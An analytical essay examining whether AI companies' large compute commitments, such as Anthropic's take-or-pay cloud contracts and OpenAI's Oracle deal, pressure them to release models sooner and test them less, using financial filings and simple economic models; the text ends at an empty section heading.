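# Do computing commitments push AI companies to release products faster and more widely?

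## How AI companies pay for computing power, and the claim that they must fill it

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, need a lot of computing power, which the industry calls compute. They buy it, lease it or sign cloud contracts that run for years, often before they know how many customers they will have. Anthropic has promised to pay up to $750 billion for compute, including leases, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. At that rate, $750 billion is about sixteen years of revenue.

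Because of sums like this, many people argue that AI companies must find a use for all the compute they must pay for. This would lead them to release models sooner, push them on more people and test them for less time.

### What compute is and what uses it

Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* defines compute capacity as the processing hardware, networking and storage that a company needs to train AI models or serve them to users. Most of the processing happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for video games that also suit the arithmetic of AI. Nvidia sells most GPUs, and Google and Amazon design their own AI chips.

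Training produces a model by running thousands of chips for weeks or months to adjust the numbers inside it until it performs well. Companies also do a good deal of research around each large training run, using smaller experiments to help decide what to train next. Inference is running a finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. A company can schedule training and research as it likes, but the amount of inference depends on what users ask for. Agents, which are AI systems that work through a task over many steps, increase it steeply because they usually need far more inference than a chat reply.

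Serving customers can be the smaller part of an AI company's computing bill. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its models to customers and $9.7 billion, about four times as much, on compute and infrastructure for research and development.

### Why companies order before they know the demand

A company can rent a few hundred chips from a cloud provider within days, but larger amounts take longer. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that it takes about half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips, one to two years to build a data centre, two to three years to build a very large one, and four to five years to build a new chip factory. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI adds a year for every tenfold increase in compute. One exception is Elon Musk's company xAI, which built its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

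Chips have since become easier to get, and electricity now takes longer to get than chips do. *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won’t Survive The AI Boom* (Burch and Margulies, 2026), an investment firm's analysis, reports a wait of 8 to 16 weeks for new Nvidia servers in June 2026. North American utilities were then quoting four to seven years for a grid connection.

Lenders' requirements make AI companies sign even earlier. Many of the smaller cloud companies borrow to build data centers, and their lenders want signed contracts with creditworthy customers as the main security, because chips lose value too quickly. The AI company therefore often has to commit before the chips are in place, and sometimes before the data center is built.

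Anthropic's customers have made no such promise. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and much of its revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice.

This leaves room for error in both directions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued for restraint in buying data centres. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, called the result a "strategic misstep" in a leaked memo and blamed it for Anthropic's throttled and unreliable service, as Ojha, in *The Compute Crunch*, recounts. The memo was a sales argument for OpenAI, but the throttling was real: during the compute shortage of 2026 Anthropic made subscribers use up their limits faster at peak hours, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*

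### Owning, leasing and buying from the cloud

An AI company can hold capacity in three ways, and most large ones now mix them.

An AI company can own its data centres and chips. Meta mostly does this, though Axios notes that it has also begun to lease heavily. Google and Amazon own vast amounts of compute and sell some of it to others. An owner has already spent most of the money, or has borrowed it and must repay the debt whether or not it uses the chips. Leaving a chip unused brings no further bill, but the chip loses value.

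An AI company can lease the chips while another firm supplies the site. Anthropic began doing this around the end of September 2026 under the name Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land, power and building and run the data centre, and Anthropic leases the compute from them for five years. Forlini says the aim is to depend less on suppliers who are also competitors.

An AI company can also buy cloud service, in which case the provider owns and operates everything and the AI company pays for access. OpenAI relies on rented cloud capacity, which in 2026 comes mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the GPU specialist CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Anthropic uses Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and since May 2026 has also bought capacity from SpaceX, whose own AI models compete with Claude. Anthropic has warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are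 also its investors, customers and rivals, could serve their own needs first.

A leading AI company typically reserves a fixed amount of cloud capacity for years. In financial terms, this is much closer to a lease than to renting a machine by the hour and switching it off at night, as a small business might.

### Take-or-pay, idle capacity and utilisation

The debate centres on a contract term called take-or-pay. Burch and Margulies explain that it requires the buyer to pay the agreed price however much compute it uses. Lenders like the term because it makes the supplier's income predictable. Some buyers go further. Meta agreed to buy any GPUs that the cloud company Nebius fails to sell to others, according to The Information, so Meta's obligation grows when demand from other customers is weak.

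Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer must pay for the machines whether or not it uses them. It could use them to serve customers or train a model, or leave them switched off. Burch and Margulies also mention penalties for under-use, which would give a buyer some reason to keep the machines running, though not necessarily for a product.

Idle capacity is compute that a company has paid for or owes money for, but that no customer or internal project is using. The company can't store it for later, so an unused hour of chip time is lost, just as an airline loses the use of an empty seat once the plane has left.

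Utilisation is the share of available compute that is doing work, but the figure depends on how it is measured. One can count the chips that have a job assigned to them, the hours in which they run, or the arithmetic they perform as a share of their theoretical maximum. The last figure is always much lower. Epoch AI gives an example in which 100 chips, each capable of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, train a model for two months at 30% utilisation and perform about 10<sup>23</sup> operations. All of those chips are busy for the whole two months, so 30% utilisation on this measure does not imply that any capacity is idle.

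TechRadar's *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* takes its headline figure from Cast AI, a company that sells software for cutting cloud costs and that looked at about 23,000 computing clusters on the three big clouds. Even if the figure is right, it describes ordinary businesses and is poor evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, whose engineers have far more reason to keep expensive chips in use.

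### The claim as a chain of premises

Spelled out, the claim that commitments drive releases needs five premises:

1. The company owes its compute bill whether or not it uses the compute.
2. Without additional demand, part of that compute would stand idle.
3. Products are the way to fill it, because research and training could not absorb the surplus and no other firm would take it over.
4. Filling it with products means releasing models earlier and more often, and offering them more widely, for instance through free tiers (the versions that users get without paying) and agents.
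5. Earlier release means less pre-release testing, that is, fewer or shorter checks of a model's safety and capabilities before users get it.

Each premise needs a different kind of evidence. Contracts can show that a company owes money for computing power, but not whether the chips are busy. A company might also release models more often and still test each one for just as long, by starting the tests earlier or hiring more testers. Someone who gave each of the five premises an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it, would give all five together about a 33% chance.

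If one developer releases early, its rivals may feel that they have to follow, including those with modest computing commitments or none. This pressure comes from rivalry, and it is easy to confuse with the pressure to pay the bill or to use idle chips. A company can face some of these pressures and not others. A start-up that rents its compute by the hour has no long-term bill and no idle capacity, but it can still lose customers to a competitor's new model. A company with a huge take-or-pay contract and fully occupied chips has a bill to meet but no idle capacity to fill. An owner that paid cash for too many chips has idle capacity but no long-term bill.

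### Who makes the claim, and who doubts it

Anthropic described part of the pressure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026. US regulators require this document before a company sells shares to the public. In a passage on its compute commitments, which Kahn quotes, Anthropic writes, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash to meet those commitments.

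This is good evidence that management connects the compute bill with the need to grow. But the sentence is about revenue, not release dates or testing, and revenue can grow without any change to either. For example, Anthropic has been steering business customers towards multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel, with a minimum spend, in return for lower prices. Needing cash is also different from needing to fill chips, because free users keep chips busy but pay nothing towards the bill. And companies list whatever might go wrong in a prospectus. In the same document, Anthropic names a failure to secure enough compute as a significant risk.

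The policy analyst Dean W. Ball comes nearer to the full claim. In a passage from June 2026 that Willison (2026) reproduces, Ball argues that the leading developers have only a few months after release to earn back what a model cost, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Every week of delay shortens that window. Ball adds that investors in $100 billion data centres are counting on a worldwide market and would not build them to serve a hundred companies chosen by the government. The argument covers both parts of the fourth premise, speed and breadth. However, Ball was criticising government policy and does not discuss testing. Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration was limiting access to the most advanced US models at the time. It is reasonable to infer that a week of tests would shorten the window as much as a week of waiting for permission. But much of the pressure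 in Ball's argument comes from how fast a model loses its lead, and a developer would feel that even if it had signed no long contracts.

Other critics support only parts of the claim. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, told a US Senate committee in June 2026 that AI companies invest in and buy from one another in ways that distort their decisions. In her *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (West 2026), she worries that OpenAI's commitments assume revenue that may never arrive, and that a shortfall could damage the wider economy. Her argument does not address when models are released or how much they are tested first. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has compared the AI business with airlines because, according to Fortune, both have high expenses, small margins and intense competition.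 Airlines do sell seats cheaply to avoid flying them empty, which fits the claim that AI companies must fill their computing capacity, but Marcus's comparison is about profits.

The technology writer Ed Zitron supports the idle-capacity premise. In *The AI Demand Bubble*, an issue of his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, he doubts that Google, Microsoft and Amazon have much of an AI business apart from what Anthropic and OpenAI spend on compute. If he is right, Anthropic or OpenAI would struggle to find anyone to take over surplus capacity, but that doesn't show that either company has a surplus.

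Two readings of Anthropic's finances count against the idea that the company is looking for ways to use up its chips in 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's long review of the prospectus, describes a company with $131 billion in hand and positive cash flow in the first half of the year, which will need more compute than it has ordered. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes takes it as given that customers' consumption is surging, and asks whether Anthropic can turn it into lasting revenue. Neither view rules out trouble later, since many of the computing contracts start in 2027 or after and customers can leave before then.

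Those who worry most about testing tend to blame pressures other than the need to fill computing capacity. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and the soaring cost of compute are putting pressure on the researchers who evaluate the most advanced models. That fits poorly with the idea that chips are sitting idle, because idle chips would be cheap to test on. Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago has modelled the problem as a race. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, her model shows that as more firms enter, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed and a smaller share to safety, even though they might all prefer a slower race. The number of rivals and the size of the reward for coming first drive this result.

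## What the contracts oblige companies to pay

The claim assumes that companies must pay for the compute they have contracted for, even if they don't use it. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the signed compute contracts in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), so they are the companies to check. Anthropic had to describe its contracts to investors before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its filings support the assumption for nearly all the payments due in the next year, but less firmly for later years. OpenAI has published no such document, and the terms of most of its contracts are unknown.

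### Why the totals for Anthropic differ

Between September and November 2026, published totals for Anthropic's commitments ranged from $475 billion to $900.9 billion. New contracts signed during that period explain only part of the spread. Anthropic's October prospectus described individual contracts but left the overall total blank, so journalists added up the contracts themselves and made different choices about what to include. The Information had already published its own count in September, in *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic filled in the total on November 2. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company raised the figure on November 10.

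| Published in 2026 | Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | $517 billion | Deals of the previous 11 months | The Information |
| October 26 | $475 billion | Cloud purchases only | Kahn |
| October 26 | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of commitments, plus an estimate for capacity starting in 2028–2031 | Forlini |
| October 26 | up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases and chip leases | Kahn |
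| November 2 | $895.4 billion | All purchases and leases signed by September 30 or since | Rijo |
| November 10 | $900.9 billion | The same, updated | EconoTimes |
| November 14 | $671.5 billion | Compute contracts at face value, without data centre leases | AIStockWire |

Kahn calls the $475 billion a minimum, but his $389.9 billion figure for the four largest contracts counts the SpaceX deal at its maximum, so the total is not a true minimum. Forlini writes that Anthropic signed the $417 billion in commitments on December 31, 2025. Most of the large contracts date from 2026, so that date is more likely the end of an accounting period.

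The $900.9 billion figure is the broadest. About half of it, an estimated $451.2 billion, is future rent on leases that Anthropic had signed but that had not begun by September 30. AIStockWire excludes data centre leases from its own total because tenants often resell leased capacity as cloud compute, so including both could count the same money twice.

Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its commitments. The $750 billion was about sixteen years of revenue at the second quarter's rate, while $900.9 billion is about thirteen years at the third quarter's rate of $17.0 billion. The payments are also spread over nearly two decades. EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion falls due by the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

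### The payments that Anthropic can't avoid

The firmest commitments are the minimum amounts Anthropic must spend with the three big cloud companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists at least $121.3 billion with Google up to July 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon up to April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft up to June 2033. Together they make up 31% of the $895.4 billion. Spread evenly over the contract terms, they come to about $34 billion a year.

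The Google and Amazon agreements contain a "true-up", under which Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less than the minimum. If it had bought only $90 billion of compute from Amazon by the end of the contract, it would owe roughly another $20 billion, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. Anthropic can end any of the three agreements if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Needing less compute than expected does not release Anthropic, as Zinner (2026) points out in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, so these are effectively take-or-pay contracts.

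Sean notes that Anthropic pays for each block of capacity only once it comes into service, and Anthropic can cancel any block that Microsoft has failed to deliver. In October, Microsoft told investors that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was running late. A late data centre lowers Anthropic's bill for a while, but it also leaves Anthropic with less compute to sell.

Anthropic also has $161.2 billion in equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026).

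### The part that could fall away

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24%, is conditional or terminable. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) lists some of the conditions. A $34.9 billion part of the contract with Lambda, a smaller cloud company, ends if Lambda can't secure the lease on its building. Nscale, another small cloud company, has promised only its "best efforts" to find financing. The commitment involving the chip maker AMD depends on agreement over price, financing and capacity.

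In these examples, whether the contract goes ahead depends mostly on the supplier's situation. If Lambda gets its building, Anthropic can no longer use that condition to leave the contract, however weak Anthropic's sales are. But a slump in demand for AI would probably make lenders less willing to finance new data centres, so some of Anthropic's commitments could lapse just as it needed less compute. Elon Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost closed to companies that depend on AI data centres for their revenue. He has an interest here, since SpaceX competes with those companies to sell compute.

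SpaceX's own agreements with Anthropic are much easier to leave. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on them into 2029, and it expects to be paying about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026. But either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic could leave one agreement by early April and the other by the end of May. Even at the full monthly rate, payments from December through May would total less than $19 billion.

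It isn't clear how these agreements are counted in the $213.8 billion. Only $4.3 billion of it falls due by September 2027, less than Anthropic would owe SpaceX for two months at full delivery. Either Anthropic could cancel more than 24% of the total, or the total leaves out most of what it would pay SpaceX after the notice period.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which it told investors costs significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. Its spending on compute rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on the short-term compute and on $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. A company that wanted to avoid fixed bills would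 have to pay similarly high prices for all its compute.

Anthropic can also put off some payments. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of its rent as notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". Instead of collecting the interest in cash each quarter, Broadcom adds it to the debt, so at 9% a $1 billion rent bill would grow to about $1.3 billion in three years.

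Amazon and Google have promised Anthropic more money, on conditions. Amazon offers up to $15 billion, released in steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Anthropic can ask Google for up to $20 billion until the end of 2030, but Google can defer part of it if Anthropic misses targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months. Zinner reports that Anthropic has so far exceeded these targets. If its revenue fell short, Google could defer money when Anthropic most needed it. This gives Anthropic another reason to keep revenue growing, besides paying for compute.

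### What Anthropic's customers have promised in return

Anthropic has much less revenue under contract than it has committed to pay its suppliers. Kahn reports that in June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations, which are revenue that customers have contracted for but the company hasn't yet earned. That is less than two-thirds of one quarter's revenue. Even if all of it arrived in time, it would cover about 15% of the $70.7 billion due in the following year.

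The comparison makes the position look worse than it is, because many reliable customers sign no long contract. In September 2026, the customers Anthropic had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then, based on the retention figure Rijo reports. But customers who can increase their spending that quickly can also cut it quickly, and many of them use the models through software that could switch to a competitor's.

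If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing, it would take in about $68 billion over the next four quarters, slightly less than the $70.7 billion it owes for compute, before paying any staff. Cape Fear Advisors has calculated two other scenarios, in which revenue grows. In the slower one, revenue totals $81.7 billion over those four quarters, and the compute bill takes most of it. If revenue instead kept growing at the third quarter's rate of 47% a quarter, it would total $193.6 billion, and the bill would take little more than a third.

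Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic checks that it could still pay for its computing commitments if revenue came in near the 10th percentile of its forecast, a level it expects to exceed about nine times in ten. Total commitments have grown a great deal since then, and outsiders can't check how the forecast has changed.

Anthropic also held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026 and could borrow another $14.8 billion. Together, Sean puts these at 2.1 times the payments due within a year. The share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Most of this went to the company, since existing shareholders planned to sell only about 3% of the shares on offer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). With that money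 added, Anthropic could cover the coming year's payments about three times over.

### OpenAI's changing figure

In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that its target was about $600 billion by 2030. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reports that the forecast had risen to $750 billion by July. *OpenAI told investors in February its compute bill would be around $600bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a presentation, prepared by OpenAI in July for a computing deal, that put the cost at $856 billion.

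OpenAI's figure probably fell from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion in three months because the company changed what it was counting, not because it had escaped more than half of its obligations. The $1.4 trillion covered eight years and seems to have included partnerships that were not yet binding, such as a plan with Nvidia for 10 gigawatts of data centres that began as a letter of intent. The $600 billion was a spending target for a shorter period. Stan adds that OpenAI described the February figure as compute and the July figure as computing power and infrastructure, so part of the later rise may come from a wider definition.

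OpenAI's totals differ less when divided by the number of years they cover. The $1.4 trillion comes to $175 billion a year over eight years. The February target comes to $120 billion a year if it covers 2026 to 2030. The $856 billion, which does cover those years, comes to about $171 billion a year, almost the same as the first figure. OpenAI's planned annual spending therefore fell and then recovered, at least on paper.

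OpenAI can revise its targets and forecasts, so none of these figures is the amount it owes. AIStockWire's total for OpenAI's signed contracts, $730.4 billion, is closer: $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, $138 billion with Amazon, and $42.4 billion with CoreWeave and the chip company Cerebras. OpenAI can cancel part of the CoreWeave and Cerebras contracts. No public document gives the cancellation terms for the other three, which make up 94% of the total, so those terms may be as strict as Anthropic's minimums or much looser.

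李 reports in *云支出目标狂飙至7500亿美元* that OpenAI withdrew from some data centre projects in Britain and Norway in 2026 and paused the expansion of its main campus in Texas. A company can often drop an announced project without breaking a signed contract, so this is only weak evidence about the $730.4 billion. It does show that OpenAI's announcements are a poor guide to what it will end up paying.

### The $300 billion Oracle contract

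OpenAI's largest single contract is with Oracle, a software company that has become a major builder of data centres. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI would pay an average of $60 billion a year for about five years, starting in 2027. OpenAI's revenue for 2026 is about $36 billion.

Neither OpenAI nor Oracle has published the penalty for leaving their contract early, but Oracle's accounts suggest that it is large. *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元* (鲍 and 张) puts Oracle's remaining performance obligations at $638 billion, 363% more than a year before. Under US accounting rules, this backlog can include only revenue from the period in which the customer is bound, and a contract must be treated as shorter if the customer can leave early without a substantial penalty. A backlog of this size almost certainly includes most of the OpenAI contract. If so, Oracle and its auditors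 believe that leaving would cost OpenAI a lot. The accounts do not show how much, or how strictly Oracle would insist on payment.

Oracle may have little to gain from insisting on full payment. The OpenAI contract makes up nearly half of its backlog, and Oracle is spending heavily to fulfil it and others. In its 2026 financial year, Oracle spent $55.7 billion on data centres and equipment, and it paid out $23.7 billion more than it took in. It planned to raise about $40 billion from lenders and shareholders. If OpenAI ran short of money, Oracle could sue for payment and risk losing its largest customer, or agree to deliver less compute over a longer period. Suppliers in this position often prefer to renegotiate. Much of the capacity is also still under construction, so the two companies could change the schedule before OpenAI owed rent on it.

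A contract gives the supplier a claim on the customer's money, but the supplier can collect only what the customer is able to pay. A company in serious trouble is therefore better placed to negotiate a lower bill than one doing slightly worse than it had hoped. A company with $100 billion in the bank, for example, has no good argument for paying less than it agreed.

### Who pays when nobody wants the capacity

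Suppliers sometimes protect themselves by finding a second buyer in advance. Meta, for example, has promised to take the GPUs that Nebius can't sell to others. CoreWeave, an Nvidia customer, disclosed in September 2025 that Nvidia would buy, until April 2032, any of its cloud capacity that other customers did not take, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion.

A backstop shifts the risk of weak demand from the supplier to a larger company. If demand fell, Meta would have to find a use for more chips when the rest of the market wanted fewer. People who argue that commitments push companies to release products faster and more widely worry about this situation. An AI company that rents from the supplier still owes its own rent. It might get better terms if it asked to end its contract early, since the supplier has another buyer, but that depends on whether the backstop covers capacity a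 customer gives back.

### Companies that own their chips

Hyperscalers such as Google, Amazon and Meta face a different kind of cost, because they own most of their chips. If one of them buys $30 billion of chips and expects them to last five years, it pays the $30 billion at the start, then records $6 billion a year of depreciation in its accounts as the chips wear out and become outdated. Depreciation reduces the profit the company reports, but the company doesn't have to pay anyone that $6 billion. If it borrowed to buy the chips, however, it has to repay the lender.

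A hyperscaler that expects demand to fall can order fewer chips next year, but a company that rents under a take-or-pay contract has already committed to pay for next year's computing. However, the hyperscaler bears the loss if its chips lose value faster than it expected, while a company that rents can move to newer chips once its contract ends. Hyperscalers can also draw on large profits from advertising, shopping or ordinary cloud services, which OpenAI and Anthropic lack.

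The distinction isn't clear-cut, because Amazon also owes rent for years ahead. It had signed $165 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Sean. The same computers can also be a fixed cost for two companies at once. Anthropic has promised Amazon $110 billion, so Amazon can build or lease data centres knowing that Anthropic must pay even if it doesn't use them. Amazon still bears the risk that Anthropic can't pay, and the promise makes up about 19% of the $578 billion in future revenue that Amazon's cloud customers have contracted for.

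### How binding the bill is over the next two years

Leading AI companies release new models every few months, so payments due within a year or two matter more to a decision about the next release than those due in 2040. These near-term payments are also more certain than the commitments as a whole. Only 6% of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic expected to pay in the year to September 2027 was conditional or terminable, compared with 24% of its total commitments, because almost all the conditional or terminable payments come later.

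Anthropic must pay nearly all of the first year's bill regardless, and it has the money to do so. Delaying a release by two months would reduce its income, but it could still make the payments. After September 2027, its commitments up to the end of 2030 average about $117 billion a year, two-thirds more than in the first year, and its current revenue would not cover them. It could reduce these commitments by ending its SpaceX contract, and some of the conditional contracts may never start. Otherwise it needs to sell much more by late 2027, and most of that revenue will come from products it develops and releases before then.

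OpenAI has less room in its budget. It expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, so it has to pay part of its compute bill with money from investors and lenders, who could provide less if its growth slowed. If the reported schedule holds, its payments to Oracle begin in 2027. OpenAI and Oracle have not made public what a delay would cost.

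## Why a fixed bill might change when a product is released

An economist would object that a bill a company must pay anyway is no reason to hurry. If the company owes $800 million this month, it pays that amount whether it releases a new model today or in four weeks. The bill is a sunk cost, so it doesn't affect which date is more profitable.

The objection is correct about the bill, but it doesn't settle what happens to the chips, which earn the company nothing while idle.

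### What a month's delay costs

A hypothetical company pays $800 million a month for 100 units of compute under a take-or-pay contract and earns $12 million a month from each unit it sells to customers. It has finished a new model and could release it now or test it for another month.

If 30 units are idle and the new model would fill them, delaying its release by a month loses $360 million in income (30 × $12 million). If customers already use all 100 units and the new model would earn 10% more on 30 of them, the same delay loses $36 million (30 × $1.2 million). The table shows the month's income minus the compute bill, and the same figure with a bill $200 million higher.

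| Illustration, $ million | Release now | Wait a month | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 units idle, bill of 800 | 400 | 40 | 360 |
| 30 units idle, bill of 1,000 | 200 | −160 | 360 |
| All units sold, bill of 800 | 436 | 400 | 36 |
| All units sold, bill of 1,000 | 236 | 200 | 36 |

The higher bill makes the company poorer but leaves the cost of waiting unchanged. Idle chips make waiting ten times as expensive.

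The example assumes that a busy unit costs no more to run than an idle one. If a busy unit costs $2 million a month more, mostly for electricity, a company that waits with 30 idle units gives up $300 million instead of $360 million. If every unit is sold, the figure stays at $36 million, because the units run whether or not the company waits.

The example also assumes that idle units have no other use. If the company's researchers could get $5 million of value a month from each unit, the company would forgo only $210 million by waiting. It might also rent the units to another firm. SpaceX trains its own models in the same data centres where it rents capacity to Anthropic, according to a passage from its prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes.

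Finally, the example assumes that no customers leave during the wait. Suppose that customers using five units went to a rival and nobody replaced them for six months. The company would lose another 5 × 6 × $12 million, or $360 million, even though it had no idle chips when it decided to wait. This pressure comes from rivalry, and it would be weaker for a company with a queue of customers, since others would take the freed units.

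The contract does raise the cost of waiting. If the company could rent compute by the month for the same $8 million a unit, it would rent only 70 units until the release, and by waiting it would forgo 30 × ($12 million − $8 million), or $120 million. Take-or-pay triples that cost because the company pays for the other 30 units whether or not it has a product to run on them. At a short-term price of $10 million a unit, which is closer to Anthropic's experience of paying extra for flexibility, the company would forgo only $60 million by waiting.

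A take-or-pay contract can push a company towards an earlier release only if the company has committed to more compute than it can otherwise use well. The size of the bill has no effect in this example, and would matter only if the company met some other condition.

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010) that it is often rational to take sunk costs into account. Past spending can provide information, affect a decision-maker's reputation, or leave them with less money and time. For an AI company with a large compute bill, having less money is the most obvious of these reasons.

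### Running out of cash

Suppose the invented company has $200 million a month of other costs, such as salaries, and $480 million in the bank. With 30 units idle, it loses $160 million each month it waits, so its cash lasts three months. After the release, it would make $200 million a month. If its engineers wanted four months of testing, it couldn't afford the fourth, however useful it would be.

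In this case the size of the bill affects how long the company can wait. If compute cost $720 million a month, the company would lose $80 million a month and could wait six months. If compute cost $640 million, the company would break even and could wait indefinitely. If it sold all its units, it would make $200 million a month while it waited, even with the full $800 million bill.

A loan would remove the deadline. Borrowing $160 million at 9% a year, the rate on the notes that Anthropic can issue to Broadcom, would cost about $1.2 million a month. That is small compared with the $360 million that the delay already costs, and a lender who believed in the new model should be willing to make the loan. A shortage of cash therefore forces an early release only when lenders and shareholders refuse to help. They might refuse because they can't tell a good model that needs another month from a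 bad one whose faults the company is hiding.

Anthropic, with its large cash reserves, is far from this position. OpenAI is more exposed because it depends on outside money.

### Debt that rewards risk

An indebted company may have a reason to take more risks well before its money runs out. Brander and Lewis (1986), in *Oligopoly and Financial Structure*, modelled two competing companies that first choose how much to borrow, then how much to produce, and only afterwards learn how good business is. If a company's operating profit R is larger than its debt D, the shareholders keep R − D. Otherwise, the creditors take all of R and the shareholders get nothing.

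Shareholders therefore care only about outcomes in which the company can pay its debts. They want to raise output until, on average across those outcomes, a little more would add nothing to profit. Normally, extra output is least profitable when business is bad. With more debt, the company goes bankrupt in more of the bad outcomes, and shareholders stop considering them. Across the outcomes that remain, extra output now looks profitable to them on average, so the company produces more. Brander and Lewis compare the company to a football team that is behind late in a game and takes risks because it would lose anyway.

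The same reasoning can apply to a release date. Suppose releasing a model now is equally likely to bring in $2 billion if it works well or $400 million if it fails badly, an average of $1.2 billion. Testing it first brings in $1.3 billion for certain, so a company without debt should test. But if the company owes $1 billion, its shareholders would get $300 million after testing and an average of $500 million from releasing now. The creditors would lose an average of $300 million from the early release. In this example, shareholders prefer to release early once the debt is above $600 million.

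Debt can also have the opposite effect. Brander and Lewis show that it reduces output if extra output adds more to profit in bad times than in good ones. For an AI company, releasing a model early may be less risky than holding it back to improve it, because an early release brings in income now. Debt would then encourage the company to wait.

When two companies compete and one borrows more, it normally produces more, and its rival responds by producing less. Some borrowing is therefore profitable, so both companies borrow. Together they produce more than they would without debt, which lowers their combined profit.

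A take-or-pay contract resembles debt because the supplier has a claim to a fixed amount before shareholders get anything. But shareholders' incentive to gamble is strong only if there is a real chance that the company won't be able to pay. For now, Anthropic has enough cash that its shareholders would bear most losses themselves. The incentive would be stronger at a company that needed each new round of funding to pay its suppliers.

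Two simplifications in the model fit AI companies poorly. It leaves out agreements that let lenders restrict what managers do, and it assumes that the two rivals have separate owners. But Google is Anthropic's rival, supplier and shareholder, so if Anthropic took a gamble at its suppliers' expense, Google could lose as a supplier and gain as a shareholder.

Later models differ on whether debt makes companies compete more aggressively. *Bankruptcy Costs and the Theory of Oligopoly* (Brander and Lewis, 1988) adds the costs of going bankrupt. More debt again leads to more output if those costs are fixed, but if they are proportional, output first falls as debt grows and then rises. Povel and Raith (2004) list three models in which indebted companies compete more aggressively, two in which they compete less aggressively and one in which either can happen. A company short of cash might compete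 less aggressively by, for example, raising prices for its existing customers instead of spending money to win new ones.

### Investors who judge growth

A company that needs to sell shares soon may want to release a model before the sale even if it has plenty of cash. Suppose investors value the company at $100 billion, including the new money, if the model is out and growing, and at $80 billion if it isn't. To raise $10 billion, the company would have to sell 10% of itself in the first case and 12.5% in the second. If the company later proves to be worth $100 billion, the extra 2.5% costs the existing owners $2.5 billion, about seven times the cost of a month's delay with 30 idle units.

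This can happen only if investors are unsure about the model. If they knew it was good and would arrive a month later, they would have little reason to pay less. A larger compute bill makes the problem worse because the company has to raise money from investors more often or in larger amounts.

The evidence that this affects AI companies is weak. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that most large investors would buy shares across the leading AI companies instead of choosing one winner, and that momentum would matter only "at the margins". Google's right to defer part of its funding if Anthropic misses its revenue targets is more concrete evidence. But those targets cover twelve months of revenue, so a short release delay would matter only if Anthropic was already close to missing them.

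Investors could also punish a company for releasing a bad model too soon, so their attention would speed up a release only if they fear slow growth more than a failed product.

### The sunk-cost fallacy

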